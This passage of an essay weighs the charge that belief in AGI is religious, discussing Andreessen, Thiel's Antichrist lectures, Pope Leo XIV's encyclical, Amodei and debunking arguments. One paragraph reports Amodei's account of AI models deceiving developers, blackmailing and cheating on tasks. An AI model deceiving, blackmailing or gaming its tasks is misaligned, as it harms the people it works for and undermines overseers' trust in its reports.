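### How much of this needs zeal?

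The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up. If someone believes that their work may help kill a great many people, ordinary conscience is enough to explain why they resign. Rotblat's resignation therefore doesn't need a religious explanation, and neither do Kokotajlo's and Coxon's. Ordinary conscience is also enough to explain why someone would take a safety job at a company they distrust, or delay a product to make it safer.

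Rotblat's colleagues are the more awkward precedent. Most of them had accepted the argument for building the bomb first, and most stayed when its premise no longer held, because by then they had a fascinating problem, a team and a war to win. Anyone who now races only because rivals are racing should be ready to stop when the rivals do. If a binding agreement came into force and a company looked for ways around it, that would be evidence of a commitment to AGI that the company's stated reasons don't explain, though ambition or money might explain it as well as zeal would.

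Ordinary reasoning from a modest probability would not be enough to make someone stop saving entirely or turn to violence. Few people are known to have stopped saving entirely, and the one alleged case of violence involves a man who may have been seriously ill.

Most believers, though, have given up strikingly little. More than 1,300 insiders signed a letter asking for the means to slow down, but so few have publicly resigned over the danger that journalists can list them by name. Most of the rest stayed in their jobs. Many may have concluded, like Hubinger, that they were more useful inside. Others probably behaved like the many churchgoers who believe in hell but spend their Sundays much as their neighbours do.

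## 2023 to 2026: the religious comparison used as an argument

In June 2023, four months before his techno-optimist manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that worry about human extinction from AI "has developed into a cult". In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), he concluded that the cult's beliefs "should not determine the future of laws and society". He was arguing against the people who wanted governments to restrict the companies he invests in.

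To prove his point, he copied a definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia and inserted AI terms in square brackets. He matched the dramatic events that change the world with bans on AI and airstrikes on data centres, and the purified world that follows with bans on AI again. The second match is poor, because a world without advanced AI would look much like 2019 rather than a purified world.

The same method works on Andreessen. He opens the essay by saying he has come "to bring the good news", the literal meaning of "gospel", and he promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". The political scientist Henry Farrell soon made the charge of religion against Andreessen himself. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the later manifesto and called its faith in technology a secular religion.

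Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay. He doesn't think AI will kill everyone either, but he objected that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" does not answer the question of whether it will. His objection is slightly unfair, because Andreessen also argued that AI is mathematics and code, that evolution has not given it a drive to survive, and that it therefore has no goals and cannot want to kill anybody.

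That argument can be checked against how AI models behave. Amodei answers it in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* by listing what developers have seen their models do, including deception, blackmail and cheating on tasks. The models misbehaved even though evolution had given them no drives. This is the right sort of evidence to argue about, though it doesn't establish that a model will ever try to kill people.

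### The same charge against the companies

By 2026, opponents of the AI companies were using the word "cult" too. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) writes that billionaires in a "cult of AI" want a world where other people are superfluous. She uses the comparison to urge anyone who cares about democracy to push back against AI companies, whereas Andreessen used it to argue for leaving them alone. She has good reason to raise the subject, because when SpaceX sold shares in June 2026, it told investors that AGI was close.

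But Maréchal describes AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic output and requires none of these traits. A critic who adds omnipotence to any forecast will make it sound religious. Many of her complaints about Elon Musk, such as his role in cutting foreign aid, would also be just as serious if he had never mentioned AGI.

Shullenberger's *Washington Post* opinion piece *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (2026) compares the Valley to the "burned-over district", the part of New York State that religious revivals swept through in the early nineteenth century. He describes the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company as a feud of "splinter sects", and argues that an industry once concerned with means has turned to ultimate ends. As evidence he cites the teenage Yudkowsky, who called the pursuit of superintelligence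 "the Interim Meaning of Life". Yudkowsky gave up that view more than twenty years ago, so the quotation is weak evidence about the founders of today's companies. Shullenberger's point about ends is better than his example, because a firm that expects to make most work unnecessary, unlike one that sells spreadsheets, needs an opinion on what people should live for.

People in the industry make the charge against one another. *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025), an Associated Press report, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who was promoting Meta's AI at the time, as saying that people talk about building one true AI "as if they think they're creating God or something". Max Tegmark, a physicist whom Andreessen would presumably place in the apocalypse cult, helped organise a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training. He told Fauria that some companies are on a "pseudoreligious pursuit".

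A few people describe their own beliefs as a religion. Ray Kurzweil eventually said yes when Fauria asked whether AI was his religion, and the belief informs his sense of purpose, but his answer is good evidence only about his own views. According to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, effective accelerationists describe their movement as a "meta-religion", though they also joke a lot.

Others use the comparison to change the subject. The computer scientist Newport, in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, tells executives to leave religion to the pope and build things people want. Russell P. Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, points out in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that some believers find talk of the end times reassuring because it shows the power of a God who is on their side. He suspects that warnings about AI advertise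 the technology in a similar way. His best example is a Super Bowl commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's Alexa+ murdering him, a scene Amazon evidently thought would help sell the product.

Johnson wants people to worry about AI's present effects on jobs, the environment and misinformation instead of speculating about superintelligence. This is sensible if superintelligence is far away or impossible, but ignoring it would be a mistake if it is close, even if the warnings about it sound religious.

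### Catholic critics and Pope Leo

An atheist who calls a belief religious usually implies that nobody reasoned their way to it, which a Catholic can't easily mean. Sammons (2026), writing as a Catholic in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, borrows Gebru and Torres's acronym and calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism". Its followers, he writes, don't believe in an afterlife, so they want technology to be their saviour and to make a heaven of this world. He objects to this as idolatry because they have put their faith in the wrong thing. He concedes that most people who get the label dispute it, but insists that it fits. He also thinks it explains why Altman and Amodei build what they say they fear, but the argument that a careful company should build it first explains that without theology.

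Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, on 15 May 2026. The Vatican's announcement, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), notes that this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The new letter also discusses work, which the pope calls "a requirement of the human condition". He warns that an advanced society with jobs for only a few would combine "material progress and anthropological regression". He uses the Tower of Babel, which its builders meant to reach heaven, as a warning against human pride. He also writes that AI systems "do not undergo experiences" and "do not feel joy or pain".

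Someone with no religion could share the pope's worry about work, but the pope's claim about experience is more contentious. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the letter's presentation on 25 May that researchers find internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease". Olah's statement and the pope's could both be true, because a state might affect a model's behaviour as fear affects a person's without the model feeling afraid.

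Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain, predicted that the industry would treat the letter as "false doctrine". Metz (2026), in *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo’s warnings are dismissed*, found something closer to indifference when he visited AGI House, a San Francisco group house for researchers and entrepreneurs. Jeremy Nixon, a co-founder of the house who used to work in Google's main AI laboratory, told him the letter read like another think-tank policy document. Nixon said the church could not have a position on AI "because they don't understand it". That evening he and his friends discussed whether the Vatican might use AI to "create a New Jerusalem". He called AI's abilities "something analogous to the Second Coming".

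Rayan Krishnan, who runs a company that tests AI models, told Metz that people say "matter-of-factly" that they want to build a machine God, and that they aren't joking. This counts against the view that all such talk is ironic. But Metz cites only two people for the claim that the belief is increasingly common among researchers. Krishnan was describing other people's views, and the second source, who named his house after AGI, is not a typical engineer.

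Other people in technology answered the pope in secular terms. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, asked how anyone would stop governments from using new powers over AI for censorship and surveillance. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, welcomed the pope's call to share AI's patents and data widely. Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (2026) describes cooperation between the Catholic Church and the AI industry, which would be unusual if the two were rival faiths.

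### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, is a Christian and means his religious language about AI literally. In autumn 2025 he gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who many Christians believe will rule before Christ returns. The organisers told the audience the lectures were off the record, but The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) drew on recordings. Thiel called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

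Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports Thiel saying that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist a few centuries ago, but is now "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work Thiel once funded. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, says Thiel is making a specific claim about their part in opposing the Second Coming, not just insulting them.

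Thiel and Sam Wolfe developed the theory in two essays for *First Things*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, traces it to a story that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. Solovyov's Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who wins the world's love by promising peace. Thiel and Wolfe's version is an administrator who talks of safety and uses the risk of catastrophe to justify regulating everyone. Lichtenberg observes that this describes almost anyone who might regulate Thiel's investments. He also objects that if regulators serve the Antichrist, no one can discuss regulation with them in good faith.

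Thiel's financial interest doesn't make him wrong. A worse problem is that nothing a regulator does could count against his theory. A cruel regulator would be a tyrant, and a kind and competent one would match Solovyov's portrait even better. Of all the arguments in this debate, Thiel's comes closest to a belief that no evidence could change. Sacks's question about censorship raises much the same worry, but people can investigate it by examining which powers an AI treaty would need and who could abuse them.

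Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026. According to National Catholic Reporter, the Catholic universities first linked to the event later denied official involvement. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) quotes the Italian bishops' newspaper *Avvenire*, which complained that Thiel's description covers "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on technology, called Thiel's ideas a "radicalization" of Western values such as individuality and competition.

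According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, Thiel told an audience in Aspen in July that the pope was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, because regulation would slow American companies down. This is an ordinary claim about international competition, and people can assess it without relying on biblical prophecy.

### Amodei against prophets

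Dario Amodei, who works in the AI industry, warned in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) that seeing practical technological goals in religious terms is dangerous. The essay is about how AI could cure most diseases and lift billions out of poverty, but he disliked the way some AI leaders talked as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.

In 2026 Amodei extended the objection to pessimists and warned against "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He complained that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks prophecies of doom and of salvation are unhelpful "for basically the same reasons".

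Amodei's alternative is to specify what kind of AI he means, admit what could prove him wrong, and ask for limited rules until there is evidence for stricter ones. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He argues like a forecaster, but some of his language sounds like a prophet's. The same essay calls the arrival of such AI a "rite of passage" and says that humanity's survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul".

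He has a commercial interest in appearing reasonable beside two kinds of fanatic. But he also makes an argument that pessimists can answer, while there is little anyone can say in reply to being called religious. He says they have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" about AI seeking power for "definitive proof", and he thinks experience with real models shows how often such tidy reasoning fails.

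### The debunking argument

People who call a belief about AGI religious in order to dismiss it are relying on an argument they seldom write out:

1. The belief that AGI will save or destroy humanity resembles religious belief.
2. People form beliefs of that kind without regard to whether they are true, out of fear, hope or the wish to belong.
3. So the belief about AGI is unjustified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which challenges how people came to hold a belief without addressing its content. Some debunking arguments work, as in the philosopher Richard Joyce's example of a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. A woman who learns that her belief came from such a pill should stop trusting it until she has checked a history book. But Napoleon did lose, so even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false.

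Sammons would reject the second step, because he thinks one religion is true and that people can have good reasons to believe it. Someone who accepts that step still has a problem, because the first step is about what people believe and the second is about how they came to believe it. Two people can predict the same thing for different reasons. In 1967 the World Health Organization began a campaign to rid the world of smallpox within ten years. A critic could have matched this goal to the biblical promise of a world without death or pain, but the last natural case of smallpox occurred in October 1977.

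A more careful critic could use the resemblance to estimate the odds. Nearly everyone who has announced that the world was about to be transformed was wrong, so a new announcement should start with a low probability, perhaps 1%. Suppose evidence then appears that is a hundred times as likely if the announcement is true as if it is false. The probability rises to about 50%. The resemblance is therefore a reason to demand strong evidence, but such evidence should still raise the critic's estimate.

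The starting figure also depends on which earlier predictions the critic counts. Preachers who named the date of Judgement Day have a terrible record, but the physicists who warned in 1939 that a single atomic bomb might destroy a whole port were right within six years. Predictions of human extinction are harder to count fairly, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Any living person would therefore find only failed predictions, whether the danger had been large or small.

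### Evidence about how people came to believe

A critic who makes the debunking argument needs evidence about what caused the belief, and Nixon supplied a little. He told Metz that he and his peers grew up with books like Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion*, rejected religion and saw AI as a more real and more powerful alternative. For them, AI seems to have filled a gap that religion left. But he also mentioned that AI had begun to solve mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for decades, which is a reason to believe in its power. The critic would have to know whether Nixon would have changed his mind if AI had failed to solve them.

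Psychologists could test some of this. They have often reminded volunteers of their own deaths to see whether it changes their opinions, and they could do the same before asking when AGI will arrive. If the reminder led people to predict earlier dates, fear of death would be influencing the forecasts. Researchers could also check whether loneliness, a loss of religious faith or a large shareholding predicts someone's timeline better than their knowledge of the field does. The simplest evidence of such influences would be forecasts that stayed the same however AI developed, but published forecasts have mostly changed. Much less is known about how people come to believe in uploading or immortality, and the debunking argument is more likely to succeed there.

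Even a religious origin does not necessarily discredit a belief that has since passed a test. The astronomer Johannes Kepler was looking for God's design when he studied the planets. He wrongly thought God had spaced them according to the five regular solids, but he also worked out that they move in ellipses, which fitted Tycho Brahe's observations.

The same test applies to sceptics. Geoffrey Hinton told Fauria that if people create thinking beings, the idea that humans are special and made in God's image "may go out the window". Anyone attached to that idea has a motive to deny that a machine could think. A translator has a motive to believe machines will never translate well, and an AI investor has a motive to believe AI is safe. Expecting next year to be much like this one is also comforting.

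Andreessen demanded to know what would falsify the fear of extinction, yet in the same essay he wrote that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". If AI replaced all existing labour, he argued, people would find new jobs, and if AI then took those, the cycle would repeat. It is hard to think of an event that would refute this. He may still be right about jobs, just as people who fear death may be right about AI. Even when each side can explain the other's beliefs by its wishes, they still have to settle the question by examining AI systems.

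### Scholars who describe

The scholars of religion who wrote for a forum on AI mostly ask instead what people in their field can notice about AI that engineers and lawyers miss. J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen of the University of Toronto wrote the forum's introduction, the Social Science Research Council's *Digital intervention*. One contributor, Suzanne van Geuns, proposes the term "AI secular religion" to mark "where to look when humans assign miracles to a coming age". A researcher can use the term this way without deciding whether the miracles will happen.

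Other contributors look beyond the Christian apocalypse. Anna Su considers AI as a deity or as a bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who helps others towards enlightenment. Ishtiaque Ahmed studies Hindu and Muslim workers in Bangladesh who label online videos as "toxic" or "safe" under rules written by officials in richer countries. Religion matters in this work even if nobody involved has heard of the singularity, because the labels affect which communities' feelings a platform protects.

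Scott and Klassen sometimes judge the ideas they describe. They ask what the singularity is "if not an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God", which comes close to using the comparison as a refutation. They also call AI a tool for recombining words and images, a poor description of systems that have started to solve mathematical problems people had struggled with for decades. They end with a remark by Monique Scheer that most new technologies turn out to be "neither everything nor nothing". That is a reasonable first guess about any invention, but it is a forecast and needs evidence as much as Kurzweil's does.

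Their approach does draw attention to things that a debate over timelines leaves out. They point out that talk of data floating in a "cloud" makes it easy to forget the mines, undersea cables and cooling systems that AI requires. Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic texts, told Fauria that such writing was originally hopeful, promising a new world to people in hardship. A reader might then ask who takes comfort from forecasts about AI, since a patient with an incurable disease and an executive who needs to raise $10 billion may repeat the same prediction for very different reasons.

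The comparison also draws reporters to people like Nixon and away from colleagues who think of AGI as a difficult piece of software. It groups together predictions that should be judged separately. Tegmark, for example, thinks AI could help to cure diseases, but says the scientific case for Kurzweil's merger of people and machines is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. Nor does the comparison help a government determine whether a new model will deceive its users, which officials need to know whatever its engineers believe.
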